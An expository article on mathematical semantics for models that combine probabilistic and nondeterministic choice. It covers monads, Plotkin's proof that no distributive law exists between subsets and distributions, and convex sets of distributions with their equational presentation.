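# Combining nondeterminism and probability in imprecise world models

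## Two kinds of uncertainty and how each is composed

An imprecise world model describes a system mathematically, giving probabilities for some of the things that may happen and only a list of options for the rest. For example, the modeller may know that a robot's wheel slips one time in ten, but know only that the door ahead of it is either open or shut. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. He used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured with numbers, and the unmeasurable kind is now called Knightian uncertainty, or nondeterminism in computer science. *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli, 2018) lists uses of nondeterminism that include modelling incomplete information, an unknown environment, freedom left to whoever implements a design, and processes that run side by side in no fixed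 order.

Probabilistic choice, written x +_p y, means x with known probability p and y with probability 1 − p. Nondeterministic choice, written x ⊕ y, means x or y, with no probability assigned to either. Each kind has a simple rule for running one uncertain step after another, but composition becomes difficult when a model contains both.

### The Ellsberg urn

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue (originally black or yellow) in unknown proportion. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg (1961) asked people to choose between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on green, and then between a bet on "red or blue" and a bet on "green or blue". People very frequently chose red in the first pair and "green or blue" in the second. No probabilities r, g and b for the three colours can explain both choices, because the first requires r > g and the second requires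 r + b < g + b, which simplifies to r < g. Many people kept their answers after seeing the conflict, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice those answers violate.

A person's knowledge of the urn can be described by a set of distributions in which red has probability exactly 1/3, green has some probability λ between 0 and 2/3, and blue has the remaining 2/3 − λ. Every distribution on the three colours is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certain red, certain green and certain blue. The urn's distributions form a straight segment parallel to the green–blue side, running from (1/3, 2/3, 0), where there are no blue balls, to (1/3, 0, 2/3), where there are no green ones. At the midpoint, all three colours are equally likely. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, use the urn as their first example of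 a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions, any of which may be the true one.

"Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. This needs justifying here because 60 balls can be split into green and blue in only 61 ways, which gives 61 separate points. But whoever filled the urn may have tossed a coin to decide between 60 green balls and 60 blue ones, and with a suitably biased coin every point between those two extremes is possible. Mio and Vignudelli (2020), in *Monads and Quantitative Equational Theories for Nondeterminism and Probability*, similarly defend convexity on the ground that anyone who can choose between two random behaviours can also make the choice by tossing a coin.

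Averaging the possible urns into one distribution loses information about how reliable the estimate is. Ellsberg granted, for the sake of discussion, that people can always form such an average. With no reason to favour green over blue, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as for an urn in which somebody has counted 30 balls of each colour. Many people would not bet on the two urns alike.

### Known chances

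D(X) denotes the set of probability distributions on X that give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. D has two operations. The unit turns an outcome x into the distribution in which x is certain. The multiplication flattens a distribution over distributions into a single distribution by taking a weighted average. Perrone (2019), in *Notes on Category Theory with examples from basic mathematics*, illustrates the multiplication with someone who draws a coin at random from a pocket and tosses it, where the pocket holds one fair coin and one with heads on both sides. Flattening the two layers of chance, the draw and the toss, gives heads probability ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4 and tails 1/4.

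A construction with a unit and a multiplication is a monad if it obeys three laws. Adding a trivial layer of certainty on the outside and then flattening must change nothing, and neither must adding one on the inside. With three layers, it must not matter whether the inner two or the outer two merge first. (A monad must also respect any relabelling of outcomes, which D plainly does.)

The laws make it possible to build long processes out of short steps. To run one uncertain step after another, apply the second step to every possible result of the first, which produces two layers, and flatten. This is Kleisli composition. Liell-Cock and Staton have an example with a robot that stands at position 0, 1 or 2 and tries on each move to advance by one, stopping for good at 2. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6. After one move from 0 the robot is at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 1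 with probability 0.6. A second move from 0 leads to the distribution (0.4, 0.6, 0) over the three positions, and a second move from 1 leads to (0, 0.4, 0.6). Flattening gives

```
0.4 · (0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.16, 0.48, 0.36)
```

This is the ordinary rule for chaining conditional probabilities. The probability of reaching the destination is the sum, over every intermediate state y, of the probability of reaching y times the probability of going from y to the destination. By the third law, a process of three moves has the same result whether a modeller first combines moves one and two or moves two and three.

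### Open choices

Without the odds, we know only that the robot may or may not advance. The matching construction is P(X), the set of finite non-empty subsets of X. (Some papers, such as *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (Zwart and Marsden, 2022), also allow the empty set, which can stand for a step with no possible result.) The unit sends x to {x}, and the multiplication takes the union of a set of sets, which erases the inner brackets. The same three laws hold, so P is also a monad.

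After one move from position 0, the possible positions are {0, 1}. The second move leads from 0 to {0, 1} and from 1 to {1, 2}, which gives the nested set {{0, 1}, {1, 2}}, whose union is {0, 1, 2}. A final position belongs to the result if at least one route leads there. Two routes lead to position 1, advancing and then failing or failing and then advancing. D adds their probabilities, 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, but P lists position 1 once and does not record the number of routes.

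The same contrast shows up in the equations that each kind of choice obeys. For probabilistic choice, with p and q strictly between 0 and 1, they are

```
x +_p x = x
x +_p y = y +_{1−p} x
(x +_q y) +_p z = x +_{pq} (y +_r z),   where r = p(1−q)/(1−pq)
```

The first line permits deleting a coin toss whose outcome makes no difference. The second, skew commutativity, permits swapping the options if their probabilities swap as well. The third is associativity, and its awkward-looking r only keeps the books straight: on both sides x has probability pq, y has p(1−q) and z has 1−p. Nondeterministic choice has the same three laws without the arithmetic:

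```
x ⊕ x = x
x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x
(x ⊕ y) ⊕ z = x ⊕ (y ⊕ z)
```

Bonchi and colleagues consider a machine that, at each step, stays in state x with probability ½ and otherwise moves permanently to y. After two steps its state is (x +_½ y) +_½ y. By associativity this equals x +_¼ (y +_⅓ y), which simplifies to x +_¼ y because y +_⅓ y is just y. The second step therefore lowers the probability of x from ½ to ¼ and raises that of y from ½ to ¾. The nondeterministic counterpart, (x ⊕ y) ⊕ y, simplifies to x ⊕ y, because repeating y adds no new option.

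Both lists are complete. Mio and Vignudelli collect the known results that the first list presents D and the second presents P. Two expressions written with +_p therefore denote the same distribution exactly when the equations in the first list can turn one into the other. The same holds for ⊕ and finite sets, using the second list. A program that simplifies models can thus work on the expressions alone.

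### Sets of distributions and distributions over sets

We can also describe the urn as a distribution over sets, whereas the segment was a set of distributions. The outcome lies in {red} with probability 1/3 and in {green, blue} with probability 2/3. This corresponds to the expression red +_⅓ (green ⊕ blue). Liell-Cock and Staton's program for the urn has the same shape. A toss determines whether the outcome is red, and if it isn't, an unknown choice determines whether it is green or blue. Choosing from {green, blue} with a coin of any bias gives green a probability between 0 and 2/3, which recovers the segment. The two descriptions agree here because only one branch leaves anything to choose.

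A set of distributions and a distribution over sets are different models in general. Suppose someone guesses the result of a fair coin toss, and nothing is known about how they guess. If they guess before the toss, they are right with probability ½ whatever they choose, so the set of distributions on {right, wrong} has a single member. If they see the result before guessing, they can be right or wrong whichever face shows. The distribution over sets then assigns probability 1 to the set {right, wrong}, and the probability of a right guess can be anything from 0 to 1. A set of distributions is the natural model when the unknown choice is made before the toss or without seeing the coin, while a distribution over sets suits a choice that can respond to chance. A distribution over sets also suits coarse observation. For example, someone who cannot tell green from blue and draws repeatedly from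 the urn with replacement will see red about a third of the time and "green or blue" otherwise.

Sets of distributions can also express more than distributions over sets. Any distribution over sets yields a set of distributions, by picking a member from each set in every possible way, but even with only three outcomes, some sets of distributions do not arise this way. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, discuss the segment between the distribution that makes red certain and the one that gives green and blue probability 1/2 each. It arises from an unknown choice between a red ball and a fair toss for the other two colours. If some distribution over sets produced this segment, every set with positive weight would contain red, because red can have probability 1. Each would also contain green or blue, because red can have probability 0. If one of these sets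 contains green, picking green from it and red from all the others gives green positive probability and blue none. This contradicts the fact that green and blue are equally likely everywhere on the segment. The same argument rules out a set that contains blue.

Verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, mostly puts nondeterministic choice before chance. In the transition systems that Bonchi and colleagues study, each state and action has a set of probability distributions over next states. Something unknown selects one of these distributions, and the next state is then drawn from it.

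### Bounds that hold for every resolution

A scheduler is a rule that resolves every nondeterministic choice in a model. Its choices may depend on what has happened so far and may be random. Once a scheduler is fixed, the only remaining uncertainty is probabilistic, so each event has a single probability.

Nobody knows which scheduler is the true one, so verification looks for bounds that hold for all of them. In the running example of Bonchi and colleagues, action a leads from state x to x₁ ⊕ (x₂ +_½ x₃), where ⊕ is a nondeterministic choice and +_½ is a fair coin toss. Action b is then possible in x₁ and x₂ but not in x₃. The sequence "a, then b" is certain to succeed if the scheduler chooses x₁, and succeeds half the time if it chooses the coin toss, so its greatest probability is 1 and its smallest is ½. Action c is possible only in x₂, so the greatest probability of "a, then c" is ½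 and the smallest is 0. An engineer checks the smallest probability if the sequence must succeed and the greatest if it must be ruled out.

Replacing each unknown choice with a fair coin, so that ordinary probability can be used throughout, can understate a risk. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) gives an example in which a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle starts to the left of the runway, at location 0, and the runway is location 1. At each of three time steps, the vehicle moves one place to the right with probability 50% if it is going slowly and 75% if it is going fast. Nothing is known about how it chooses its speed. A sensor reports the true location 90% of the time and otherwise reports one of the three locations at random. Its readings are 0, 1 and 2, where 2 means "past the runway". Given these readings, the probability that the vehicle is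 still on the runway is at most about 3.6%, however it chooses its speeds. If a fair coin determines each speed, the probability is about 2.2%, which is too low to serve as a guaranteed upper bound.

The gap can be much larger. If an accident requires ten unknown two-way choices all to go the wrong way, treating each choice as a fair coin flip gives the accident a probability of 1 in 1,024, while some scheduler makes it certain. Gürtler and Kaminski note that the fair-coin answer can be arbitrarily low compared with the true maximum. Trying every deterministic resolution gives a sound answer, but a program with n coin flips of either kind may need up to 2ⁿ calculations.

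For a system of any size, then, the bound has to be computed from the system's parts, using a rule that flattens nested sets and distributions. The distribution monad D and the powerset monad P each have a flattening rule, but composing them does not produce a monad, as Zwart and Marsden recount.

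## Why there is no distributive law between subsets and distributions

Varacca and Winskel (2006), in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, use a program of three commands to show how the problem appears in practice. The commands act on one variable X, which is 0 or 1.

```
c1   toss a fair coin and store the result (0 or 1) in X
c2   set X to 0
c3   set X to 0 or 1 nondeterministically
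```

Suppose the meaning of a command is a map from each starting value of X to a finite set of distributions over the final value. There is an obvious rule for running two commands in a row. Take a distribution that the first command allows. For each value of X with positive probability, pick one of the distributions that the second command allows from that value, and average the picks using the probabilities of the values. Then collect the averages for all possible picks.

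If we combine c1 and c2 first, X is 0 after both commands whatever the coin shows, so the pair amounts to "set X to 0". This leaves c3 with a single starting value and a single pick, so the probability that X ends at 1 is either 0 or 1.

If we instead combine c2 and c3 first, the pair allows either a certain 0 or a certain 1 from each starting value. After c1 there are two starting values, each with probability ½, and the rule makes a separate pick for each. Picking 1 for both gives X = 1 with probability 1, picking 0 for both gives probability 0, and the two mixed picks give ½. So the possible probabilities of X = 1 are {0, 1} for (c1; c2); c3, but {0, ½, 1} for c1; (c2; c3). The brackets should not affect the result, because they only record which part we calculate first. Gürtler and Kaminski still warned language designers about this mismatch in 2026.

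The missing ½ depends on information about the coin. When the program runs, a scheduler with access to the whole history can set X to 1 if the coin came up 1 and to 0 otherwise. In the calculation that starts with c1; c2, both histories end with X = 0, and D adds their probabilities into one entry. A scheduler with access only to the current state must then treat both cases the same way. The command c2 causes this by mapping two states to one, although it involves no probabilistic or nondeterministic choice.

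In this example the largest and smallest probabilities of X = 1 are the same under both bracketings, so either one works for an engineer who needs only those two numbers. But only one bracketing allows X = 1 to have probability 1/2. Varacca and Winskel point out that a scheduler without memory can recover the missing value by tossing its own coin, which is the idea behind using convex sets.

### Beck's four equations

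A monad built from sets of distributions needs a way to flatten PDPD, a set of distributions over sets of distributions, into PD. If the middle D and P could be swapped, the result would be PPDD, and the two monads' own multiplications would flatten PP to P and DD to D. The swap would have type DP ⇒ PD, turning a distribution over sets into a set of distributions. In 1969, Jon Beck worked out which conditions on such a swap are enough to make the combination a monad. A swap that meets them is called a distributive law, after the arithmetic rule a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c, which turns a product of sums into a sum of products.

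Write λ for the swap, η for a monad's unit and μ for its multiplication. P(f) means applying f to every member of a set, and D(f) means applying f to every outcome of a distribution. Beck's equations for DP ⇒ PD are

```
unit of D:             λ ∘ η_D    = P(η_D)
unit of P:             λ ∘ D(η_P) = η_P
multiplication of D:   λ ∘ μ_D    = P(μ_D) ∘ λ ∘ D(λ)
multiplication of P:   λ ∘ D(μ_P) = μ_P ∘ P(λ) ∘ λ
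```

The unit equation for D applies when chance plays no part. If the set {x, y} is certain, λ must return {x, y}, where x and y now stand for the distributions in which each is certain. The unit equation for P applies when there is nothing to choose, and requires λ to send {x} +_½ {y} to the set whose only member is x +_½ y. The multiplication equation for D requires that, for two layers of chance over sets, flattening the chance and then swapping gives the same result as swapping twice and then flattening. The multiplication equation for P requires the same for chance over sets of sets, with taking unions in place of flattening.

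λ must also be natural, meaning that it respects relabelling. Renaming the outcomes before applying λ must give the same result as renaming them afterwards, even if two outcomes end up with the same name. Beck proved that any natural λ satisfying the four equations makes PD a monad.

The obvious candidate for λ picks one member from each set in every possible way. It sends {a, b} +_½ {c, d} to the four even mixtures a +_½ c, a +_½ d, b +_½ c and b +_½ d. Renaming c as a and d as b turns these mixtures into a, b and a +_½ b. If the renaming comes first, both sets become {a, b}, the coin toss no longer matters, and picking a member gives only a and b. So the candidate is not natural. It fails in the same way as the program did, because two different outcomes of a random choice become identical and can no longer be treated differently.

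### Plotkin's proof

A cleverer rule might still exist. Varacca and Winskel print a proof, whose idea they credit to Gordon Plotkin, that none does.

Suppose there is a distributive law λ. Let Ξ be {a, b} +_½ {c, d}, as above, and let R be the set of distributions λ(Ξ). Plotkin constrains R by renaming the four outcomes in three ways.

| Renaming | Ξ becomes | λ of the result | Equation used |
|---|---|---|---|
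| f₁: c to a, d to b | {a, b} | {a, b} | unit of D |
| f₂: c to b, d to a | {a, b} | {a, b} | unit of D |
| f₃: b to a, d to c | {a} +_½ {c} | {a +_½ c} | unit of P |

The map f₁ turns Ξ into {a, b} +_½ {a, b}, which is {a, b} because a toss between identical options changes nothing (x +_½ x = x). The unit equation for D then requires λ to return certain a and certain b, but no mixture of the two. By naturality, f₁ must turn every distribution in R into one of these. Since f₁ sends only a and c to a, and only b and d to b, each member of R puts all its probability on {a, c} or all of it on {b, d}.

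Under f₂ the second set becomes {b, a}, which is {a, b} again because order doesn't matter in a set (x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x). By the same reasoning, each member of R puts all its probability on either {a, d} or {b, c}.

Together, these two constraints allow each distribution in R only one possible outcome. For example, a distribution confined to both {a, c} and {a, d} must assign probability 1 to a, and the other three combinations likewise leave only b, c or d. R can therefore contain at most these four distributions.

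The lower bound comes from f₃. It turns {a, b} into {a} and {c, d} into {c}, since repeating an option adds nothing (x ⊕ x = x), so Ξ becomes {a} +_½ {c}. By the unit equation for P, λ sends this to {a +_½ c}. Naturality then requires R to have at least one member, which f₃ must turn into an even mixture of a and c. But renaming a certain outcome cannot produce a mixture, so λ cannot exist.

The proof works whether or not P allows infinite sets or the empty set. It uses naturality three times and both unit equations, but neither of the multiplication equations. Anyone who wants to keep D, P and naturality therefore has to weaken a unit equation. Goncharov, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Only Distributive Law Over the Powerset Monad* that weakening the one for D leaves a single candidate over the full powerset monad.

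### Equations that repeat a variable

Plotkin's argument shows that no law exists, but a theorem that Gautam published in 1957 explains better why the obvious one fails. The connection runs through another result of Beck's. A law DP ⇒ PD exists exactly when there is a uniform way to extend +_p from elements to subsets, compatible with P's unit and multiplication, so that the equations for +_p continue to hold. The natural attempt combines every member of one set with every member of the other:

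```
U +_p V = { u +_p v : u ∈ U, v ∈ V }
```

Gautam asked which equations still hold when operations act on subsets in this way. For non-empty subsets, they are the trivial equations, which have the same expression on both sides, and those in which no variable occurs more than once on either side. Skew commutativity and associativity satisfy this condition. The equation x +_p x = x fails because x occurs twice on the left, and each occurrence can stand for a different element of the subset. For example, if U = {a, b} and p = ½, then U +_½ U contains a, b and a +_½ b, whereas U contains only a and b.

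If subsets may be empty, equations with a variable that appears on only one side fail too, as Parlant, Rot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Preservation of Equations by Monoidal Monads*. For example, x·0 = 0 holds for numbers, but multiplying the empty set by {0} gives the empty set, not {0}. This doesn't affect the three equations for +_p, because each has the same variables on both sides.

The opposite swap, PD ⇒ DP, runs into the same obstacle. The natural way to extend ⊕ to distributions is to draw from the two distributions independently, but Parlant and colleagues show that this can break x ⊕ x = x. Suppose a fair coin decides between the sets {a} and {b}. Drawing twice independently and taking the union gives {a} with probability ¼, {b} with probability ¼, and {a, b}, which the original distribution never produces, with probability ½.

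Some monads preserve every equation, including those that repeat a variable. The reader monad, for example, describes outcomes that depend on a fixed state, and looking up the same state twice gives the same answer. *Layer by layer* (2017) notes that a monad of this kind has a distributive law with any other monad. Varacca and Winskel instead change D by deleting x +_p x = x from the theory of probability. Every remaining equation meets Gautam's condition, so they obtain a distributive law. The resulting objects are called indexed valuations.

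It is also possible to keep x +_p x = x and simply demand that probabilistic choice distribute over nondeterministic choice as an equation:

```
x +_p (y ⊕ z) = (x +_p y) ⊕ (x +_p z)
```

A distributive law in Beck's sense requires more than the distributive equation. The equation can hold in a suitable algebra, but it has a consequence that ordinary sets violate. We can rewrite a ⊕ b as (a ⊕ b) +_½ (a ⊕ b), and distributing +_½ over ⊕ then gives a ⊕ b ⊕ (a +_½ b). The options a and b must therefore be equivalent to a, b and their even mixture, but these are different finite sets of distributions. They become equal only after convex closure, which adds all mixtures, and the resulting construction is no longer the plain composite PD.

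### The properties that cause the failure

Zwart and Marsden turn Plotkin's proof into a test that applies to many other pairs of monads. They work with expressions instead of sets and distributions. If a law DP ⇒ PD existed, one could rewrite every expression that mixes +_p and ⊕ so that all the ⊕ signs are outside and all the +_p signs inside, and the result would be essentially unique. For PD ⇒ DP, the +_p signs would be outside. Their Theorem 3.6 gives six conditions on one operation from the outer theory and one from the inner theory that together rule out such a rewriting.

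| Condition | DP ⇒ PD (outer ⊕, inner +_½) | PD ⇒ DP (outer +_½, inner ⊕) |
|---|---|---|
| The outer operation is commutative | x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x | x +_½ y = y +_½ x |
| The outer operation is idempotent | x ⊕ x = x | x +_½ x = x |
| Anything equal to outer(x, y) contains no variable except x and y | holds | holds |
| The inner operation is idempotent | x +_½ x = x | x ⊕ x = x |
| Anything equal to x alone contains no variable except x | holds | holds |
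| Anything equal to inner(x, y) contains at least two variables | holds | holds |

The three conditions about variables are easy to check. Every equation for ⊕, and every equation for +_p with p strictly between 0 and 1, has the same variables on both sides, so rewriting never adds or removes a variable. Some presentations of D also allow p = 1, and then x +_1 y equals x although it contains y. Zwart and Marsden handle this case by requiring the conditions only for a smaller set of expressions, provided that the set is closed under renaming variables and every expression equals one in the set. The expressions without +_0 and +_1 form such a set.

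The table shows that a swap is impossible in either direction. For PD ⇒ DP, Plotkin's proof works as before with sets and distributions exchanged. The supposed law would turn the set containing a +_½ b and c +_½ d into a distribution over sets, Q. Under f₁ and f₂, both members of the original set become a +_½ b, which leaves nothing to choose, so the law must return {a} +_½ {b}. Every set with positive probability in Q therefore has just one member. Under f₃, the original set becomes {a, c}, with no chance involved, so the law must return {a, c} with certainty. But f₃ cannot map a one-member set to {a, c}, so this law cannot exist either.

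Varacca had stated the result for PD ⇒ DP in 2003, but without a proof. The theorem also covers P with itself, where Klin and Salamanca had already refuted repeated claims in the literature that a law existed. For D with itself, it gives the new result that no distributive law swaps two layers of chance. Zwart and Marsden also show that the operations need not have exactly two arguments, and that other assumptions can replace commutativity. This style of proof relies more on idempotence, although in one variant an operation with a neutral element can replace one of the idempotent ones. The theorem does not apply to the reader monad, whose theory contains idempotent operations but no commutative one.

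Related obstacles appear when a model includes running time. According to *What Monads Can and Cannot Do with a Few Extra Pages* (2023), no distributive law moves finite subsets, or finite distributions, past the delay monad, which describes computations that may take any number of steps.

### No law, no monad, no semantics

Even without a distributive law, PD could in principle carry a monad structure unrelated to those of P and D. Zwart and Marsden regard such a structure as much less useful, since nothing would guarantee a strong relationship between the parts and the whole. Beck's construction, which requires a distributive law, does guarantee one, because D and P both embed in the resulting monad and its multiplication is built from theirs.

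PD has no monad structure. Dahlqvist and Neves (2018) prove this in *Compositional semantics for new paradigms* for the powerset monad with the empty set included, answering a question raised by Keimel and Plotkin. They first determine the possible units. A unit has to treat all outcomes uniformly, and only two maps from X to PD(X) do so. One sends every x to the empty set, and the other sends x to the set whose only element is the distribution that gives x probability 1.

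The unit cannot map everything to the empty set. One of the monad laws says that applying the unit to a set of distributions and then flattening must return the original set. If the unit always gives the empty set, flattening has the same input every time, so it cannot return a different result for each original set.

With the other unit, Dahlqvist and Neves apply the supposed multiplication to the set whose only member is Ξ, and rename the outcomes as Plotkin did. The monad's two unit laws replace Beck's two unit equations in the argument. Under f₁ and f₂, they force the flattened set to contain only outcomes that are certain, and under f₃ they force it to contain a proper mixture. The proof does not use associativity, so even without the associative law, PD has no natural flattening that satisfies both unit laws.

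Dahlqvist and Neves state the theorem only for PD, but the argument also works for DP if sets are finite and non-empty. The only possible unit then sends x to the distribution that gives {x} probability 1. We put the two distributions {a} +_½ {b} and {c} +_½ {d} into a set, give that set probability 1, and apply the supposed multiplication. The renamings f₁ and f₂ allow only one-member sets in the result, but f₃ requires a set that it maps to {a, c}.

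Dahlqvist and Neves also rule out an operation inside D that behaves like ⊕, which would have made composites unnecessary. For distributions with rational probabilities, they show that the only uniform ways to combine two distributions are the operations +_p with a fixed p, and that only +_½ treats the two options alike. A modeller who wants a symmetrical choice within D must therefore use a fair coin, the replacement that understated the risk in the runway example.

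The theorems don't rule out a sound semantics for programs with both kinds of choice. They concern one way of assigning meanings, in which every command denotes a plain set of distributions and a uniform flattening rule combines the commands. We can still work out the behaviour of the three-command program by drawing the tree of its possible runs and listing the schedulers. But we lack a way to recover that behaviour from the meanings of the separate commands when those meanings are elements of PD.

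One response is to accept that the result depends on the bracketing. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) does this for a different combination, chance with failure, where the aim is to rescale the remaining probabilities after some runs have failed. The only distributive law for this combination treats any chance of failure as total failure, which makes it useless for rescaling, so the paper studies a non-associative composition.

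Varacca and Winskel keep associativity by changing what commands mean. For a small language with random assignment, nondeterministic choice and if-statements but no loops, they give two semantics in which the meaning of c; c′ depends only on the meanings of c and c′. They prove that both match the program's runs exactly. The first uses indexed valuations, which list equal outcomes separately if they arose in different ways. It corresponds to schedulers that never toss coins. Under this semantics, c1; c2 leaves two entries for X = 0, each with probability ½. The command c3 can treat them differently, and both bracketings give the probabilities {0, ½, 1} for X = 1. The second semantics uses convex sets and corresponds to schedulers that may toss coins. Both bracketings then allow every probability from 0 to 1 for X = 1.

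## Convex sets of distributions and the equations they obey

The convex-set monad C avoids the mismatch between bracketings by allowing only sets that contain all mixtures of their members. For a set of outcomes X, C(X) contains the non-empty, finitely generated convex sets of distributions on X. Each such set consists of all the mixtures of some finite list of distributions. It is an interval of probabilities when there are two outcomes, and a point, segment or polygon in the triangle used for the Ellsberg urn when there are three.

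The unit of C turns an outcome x into the set whose only member gives x probability 1. For sequencing, C keeps the rule that failed for finite sets of distributions, and only the sets have changed. Suppose the first step leads to a set S of distributions, and the second step leads from each state x to a set f(x). For each d in S, averaging picks from the sets f(x) with the weights d(x) gives a weighted Minkowski sum, and the result of both steps is the union of these sums:

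```
S then f  =  union, over all d in S, of  { Σ_x d(x)·e_x  :  e_x in f(x) for each x }
```

### Two moves of an imprecise robot

Suppose the robot tries to advance from position 0 to 1 to 2, and each attempt succeeds with some probability between 0.5 and 0.7. One move from position 0 leads to the segment of distributions between (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.7, 0). One move from position 1 leads to the segment between (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.3, 0.7).

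For two moves from position 0, start with the endpoints. If the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, the robot is then at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each position has two extreme options for the second move. If the chance of success is then 0.7 at position 0 and 0.5 at position 1, the average is

```
0.5 · (0.3, 0.7, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (0.15, 0.60, 0.25)
```

There are eight such combinations:

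| Chance of success, first move | Second move, from 0 | Second move, from 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | (0.25, 0.40, 0.35) |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | (0.15, 0.60, 0.25) |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.15, 0.50, 0.35) |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.15, 0.50, 0.35) |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | (0.15, 0.36, 0.49) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | (0.09, 0.56, 0.35) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.09, 0.42, 0.49) |

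The distribution (0.15, 0.50, 0.35) appears twice and is a mixture of (0.25, 0.40, 0.35) and (0.09, 0.56, 0.35). The other six are the corners of a hexagon, which is the result of the two moves. The robot reaches its destination with probability between 0.25 and 0.49. Combining the endpoints and then filling in the mixtures was enough to find the hexagon. Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2020), in *Presenting convex sets of probability distributions by convex semilattices and unique bases*, prove that this shortcut always works.

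The rule allows the chance of success to change between moves and to depend on the position. If every attempt instead has the same unknown chance p of success, the robot ends at position 1 with probability 2p(1 − p), which lies between 0.42 and 0.50, whereas the hexagon allows anything from 0.36 to 0.60. The bounds from C are then still sound but looser than necessary.

### Why the brackets no longer matter

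The program c1; c2; c3 tosses a fair coin to set X, then sets X to 0, then sets X to 0 or 1 nondeterministically. Each set of distributions on {0, 1} corresponds to the set of probabilities it allows for X = 1. This set is {½} after c1, {0} after c2 and [0, 1] after c3.

If we combine c1 and c2 first, X is certainly 0, and c3 leads from there to [0, 1]. If we combine c2 and c3 first, the pair leads to [0, 1] from either starting value. Putting c1 in front then gives the set of all averages ½u + ½v with u and v in [0, 1], which is again [0, 1].

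In general, suppose two histories reach the same state with probabilities a and b, and a scheduler continues with distribution d after the first and e after the second. If the calculation has already merged the histories, it can use only one distribution for the state. The weighted average (a·d + b·e)/(a + b) contributes exactly as much to the final result as the two separate choices. This average is always available when the set of options is convex, but it is usually missing from a finite set.

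A scheduler without memory produces this average by tossing a coin with bias a/(a + b). Mio and Vignudelli credit Roberto Segala with first observing that convexity corresponds to schedulers that make random choices. Varacca and Winskel mention a similar finding for stochastic games, where coin tosses can also replace memory.

Convexity is less natural when whoever makes the choice has no source of randomness. If c3 is a switch that somebody sets once, the probability of X = 1 is either 0 or 1, and C adds every value in between. This doesn't change worst-case bounds, because the average under a mixture always lies between the lowest and highest averages of the distributions being mixed. But if schedulers must be deterministic, it gives the wrong answer to questions such as whether X can be 1 with probability exactly ½.

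### The seven equations

Both kinds of choice act on convex sets U and V:

```
U ⊕ V    = all mixtures of members of U and members of V
U +_p V  = { p·u + (1−p)·v  :  u in U, v in V }
```

For the intervals [0.2, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], ⊕ gives [0.2, 1] and +_½ gives [0.4, 0.7].

A convex semilattice is any algebra with operations ⊕ and +_p, for each p strictly between 0 and 1, that satisfies seven equations. Three are the laws for +_p (idempotence, skew commutativity and associativity), and three are the corresponding laws for ⊕. The seventh is distributivity:

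```
x +_p (y ⊕ z) = (x +_p y) ⊕ (x +_p z)
```

The convex sets in C(X) satisfy all seven equations. Idempotence of +_p, which fails for ordinary subsets, holds here because a convex set already contains the mixtures of its members.

Varacca and Winskel read distributivity as indifference to whether the environment chooses before or after the toss. That is right only if a choice made beforehand may be a complete plan, with a decision for each result of the toss. Consider again the person who guesses the result of a fair coin after seeing it. Their situation is (right ⊕ wrong) +_½ (wrong ⊕ right), where the first bracket applies if the coin shows heads and each bracket lists "guess heads" before "guess tails". Distributing +_½ over ⊕ gives four plans:

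```
always guess heads      right +_½ wrong
always guess tails      wrong +_½ right
guess what shows        right
guess the opposite      wrong
```

Someone who guesses without seeing the coin has only the first two plans, and each is right half the time. Distributivity therefore preserves the difference between informed and uninformed choice.

The numbers from 0 to 1 also form a convex semilattice if +_p is the weighted average and ⊕ is the maximum, as Bonchi and colleagues showed in 2018. Distributivity holds because averaging with a fixed number doesn't change which of two numbers is larger. The minimum also works for ⊕. Closed intervals form a convex semilattice too, if ⊕ takes the minimum of the lower ends and the maximum of the upper ends. A program analyser that simplifies an expression using the seven equations therefore cannot change the greatest or smallest probability of any event.

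### The convexity law

The calculation that turned a ⊕ b into a ⊕ b ⊕ (a +_½ b) works for any p strictly between 0 and 1:

```
x ⊕ y = (x ⊕ y) +_p (x ⊕ y)                           idempotence of +_p
      = (x +_p x) ⊕ (x +_p y) ⊕ (y +_p x) ⊕ (y +_p y)  distributivity
      = x ⊕ (x +_p y) ⊕ (y +_p x) ⊕ y                  idempotence of +_p
```

The last line already contains x +_p y, so adding another copy changes nothing, by idempotence of ⊕. Hence

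```
x ⊕ y = x ⊕ y ⊕ (x +_p y)
```

This is the convexity law. The first step introduces a coin toss with the same options on both sides. Distributivity then allows a different decision for each result, so the scheduler can use a coin that was not in the program. Bonchi and colleagues extend the law by induction, showing that any mixture of finitely many options is redundant.

Anyone who rejects coin-tossing schedulers must therefore reject distributivity or one of the two idempotence laws. Indexed valuations do without idempotence of +_p.

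### Why the equations are complete

The main theorem is that the equations of convex semilattices present C. Every set in C(X) is the value of some expression that combines outcomes with ⊕ and +_p, and two expressions have the same value exactly when the seven equations can turn one into the other. Bonchi and colleagues published a proof in 2018. They reported that the result was to some extent known, citing personal communication with Gordon Plotkin, but that they could not find a proof in the literature.

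That first proof shows that C(X) is the free convex semilattice on X. Suppose we assign each outcome in X a value in a convex semilattice A. The value of a distribution is then the corresponding mixture of its outcomes' values, and the value of a convex set comes from combining the values of any finite list of its generators with ⊕. The hard part is to show that this value doesn't depend on the choice of generators. Two lists that generate the same set consist of mixtures of each other's members, so by the convexity law both have the same value as the two lists joined together.

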